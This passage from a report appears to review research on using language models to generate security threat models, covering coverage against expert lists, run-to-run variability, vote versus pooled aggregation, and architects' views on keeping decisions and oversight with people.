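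*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 100 cloud system designs, each with a reference threat model written by security engineers. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 covered 95% of the reference entries when the researchers classified threats by the six STRIDE types, but only 44% when they used MITRE ATT&CK, a much more detailed catalogue of attackers' techniques. A high STRIDE score may therefore mean only that a model named the right general type of threat.

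The study also gives some evidence on whether diagrams are worth the effort. The models always had the code that sets up the cloud system, and in some tests they also got a diagram written as code. With no worked examples in the prompt, all six covered more of the STRIDE entries with the diagram, by 0.4 to 5.4 percentage points, though some of these gains are too small to distinguish from chance. With three worked examples, five models again did better with the diagram, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's coverage fell from 32% to 20%.

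*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) used a series of AI agents to read an application's code, list threats and break each one down into an attacker's steps. Across seven applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 steps. A panel of language models rated the quality of the threats, attack steps and proposed fixes at 0.63 to 0.68 out of 1.

The same panel accepted only 29% of the links from those steps to known attack techniques, compared with 63% for a single request to the same model. Leo and colleagues traced the low rate to a small matching program in the pipeline. The staged system covered more threats and gave more uniform results, but each item from the single request was at least as good.

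No published study appears to have compared the threats found by the strongest models of late 2026 with experts' lists for the same system. Results for older models probably understate what current ones can find, but they don't show by how much.

### Whether programs make reviews more repeatable

A rule-based tool gives the same list of threats every time for the same diagram and rules, so it also leaves out the same threats every time. Everyone who runs Microsoft's tool on that version of VulnBank will miss the same ten AI weaknesses.

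A language model's list of threats can change even if the diagram doesn't. For each token it writes, the model calculates a probability for every possible token. With greedy decoding, the program always takes the most likely one, so the same input should give the same output. With sampling, it draws a token at random according to those probabilities.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well eight fairly small models could classify six threats to 5G phone networks by STRIDE type, under 52 configurations in all. The choice between greedy decoding and sampling significantly affected the models' behaviour and how often they gave a valid answer. Greedy decoding removes random variation, but it can produce the same wrong answer every time. Larger models usually did better, but not consistently enough for the researchers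 to consider them reliable.

Prompt wording can affect the list of threats more than randomness does. In Munshi and colleagues' study, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's STRIDE coverage from 61% to 79%, but cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 57% to 32%. Two reviewers who each write their own prompt could therefore get very different lists from the same model. The company should keep the model version, prompt, settings and exact input files constant, and store them with the list.

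There is less evidence on how much the lists for a single system vary from run to run. Munshi and colleagues ran every test three times and reported small margins of error, mostly under three points for STRIDE. But these margins apply to averages over 100 designs, so two lists for the same design could differ much more. Adamov and colleagues also ran each ThreMoLIA configuration three times, but published only the combined results.

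Running the model several times helps, and the team can combine the lists in two ways. It can vote, keeping only threats that appear in at least half of the runs, which is how Pourhanifeh and colleagues combined ten sampled answers. Or it can pool the runs and keep every threat that appears at least once. If the runs are independent, ten of them have these effects:

| Chance that one run finds a threat | Threat is on the voted list | Threat is on the pooled list | Two single runs disagree about it | Two voted lists disagree | Two pooled lists disagree |
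|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 89% | 32% | 6% | 19% |
| 50% | 62% | Over 99% | 50% | 47% | Under 1% |
| 70% | 95% | Over 99% | 42% | 9% | Under 1% |

Voting makes the list more consistent for threats that the model usually finds, but it nearly always discards a threat that appears in only a fifth of the runs, which might be the refund attack. Pooling keeps such a threat 89% of the time, but it also keeps anything the model invented in a single run. Pooling is usually better for a security review because reviewers can reject false threats, but they can't assess a real one that was left off the list. The team can note beside each threat how many runs found it.

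Neither method can recover a threat that the model never finds. For that, the company needs a different source, such as a person, a rule-based tool or a model from another developer. The rules can supply a fixed minimum list of threats, and the models can add to it.

Ordinary code can easily catch some errors. In Leo and colleagues' system, a program rejects any threat that doesn't refer to a component found in the application's code, and the model has to try again. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), the plan for the tool that Adamov's team later tested, proposed checks that need no list of correct answers. A tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect. For example, if the support agent's team renames every component, the threats should stay the same apart from the names. If the team removes the refund tool, the refund threats should disappear.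 A list that fails either check is unreliable, though one that passes may still be incomplete.

Giving two reviewers the same model-generated list of threats will probably make them agree more, but partly because both start with its mistakes. In the earlier pilot with students, advice from GPT-3.5 Turbo made them accept more invented threats as well as more real ones. Reviewers should write their own lists before they open the model's, so that the company can see which threats the model added and which it missed.

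### What architects would leave to people

The 22 participants in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion at a software conference in July 2026 largely agreed that people rather than AI should make architectural decisions, answer for the results and write the rules that constrain AI. One participant's organisation has a document of such rules that no AI may change. For the support agent, programs could therefore extract diagrams, draft records and propose threats, while people would set the tiers, the £20 limit and the conditions for release.

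Participants would accept some AI proposals they did not fully understand if a mistake could do only limited damage. They wanted more human checking where a decision was uncertain and hard to reverse. By that standard, a model could add a threat to the support agent's list without much scrutiny, but a person should check carefully before removing one.

Asking people to approve everything would lead to confirmation fatigue, which van Heesch and colleagues call "fly-by approval" and compare to dismissing cookie banners. A reviewer who must sign off a new threat list after every code change could easily develop this fatigue. The company could require a signature only when a change adds a route, raises a tier or removes a threat.

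The group did not settle who should be accountable for a system too large for one person to understand. Some participants suggested making the AI's supplier liable, and others wanted enough staff to oversee it properly. The participants had chosen to attend a session on the subject. Of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire, 12 were academics, and 14 rated their own skill with AI tools as novice or intermediate.

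Participants also pointed out that there is no established way to verify the instructions, rules and tests that a company puts around its AI tools. Good results don't prove that these checks work, because the task may have been easy. The support agent's team can at least make a copy of the project, delete the courier's website from the threat model or remove the approval step from the tool runner, and see whether any check catches the change.
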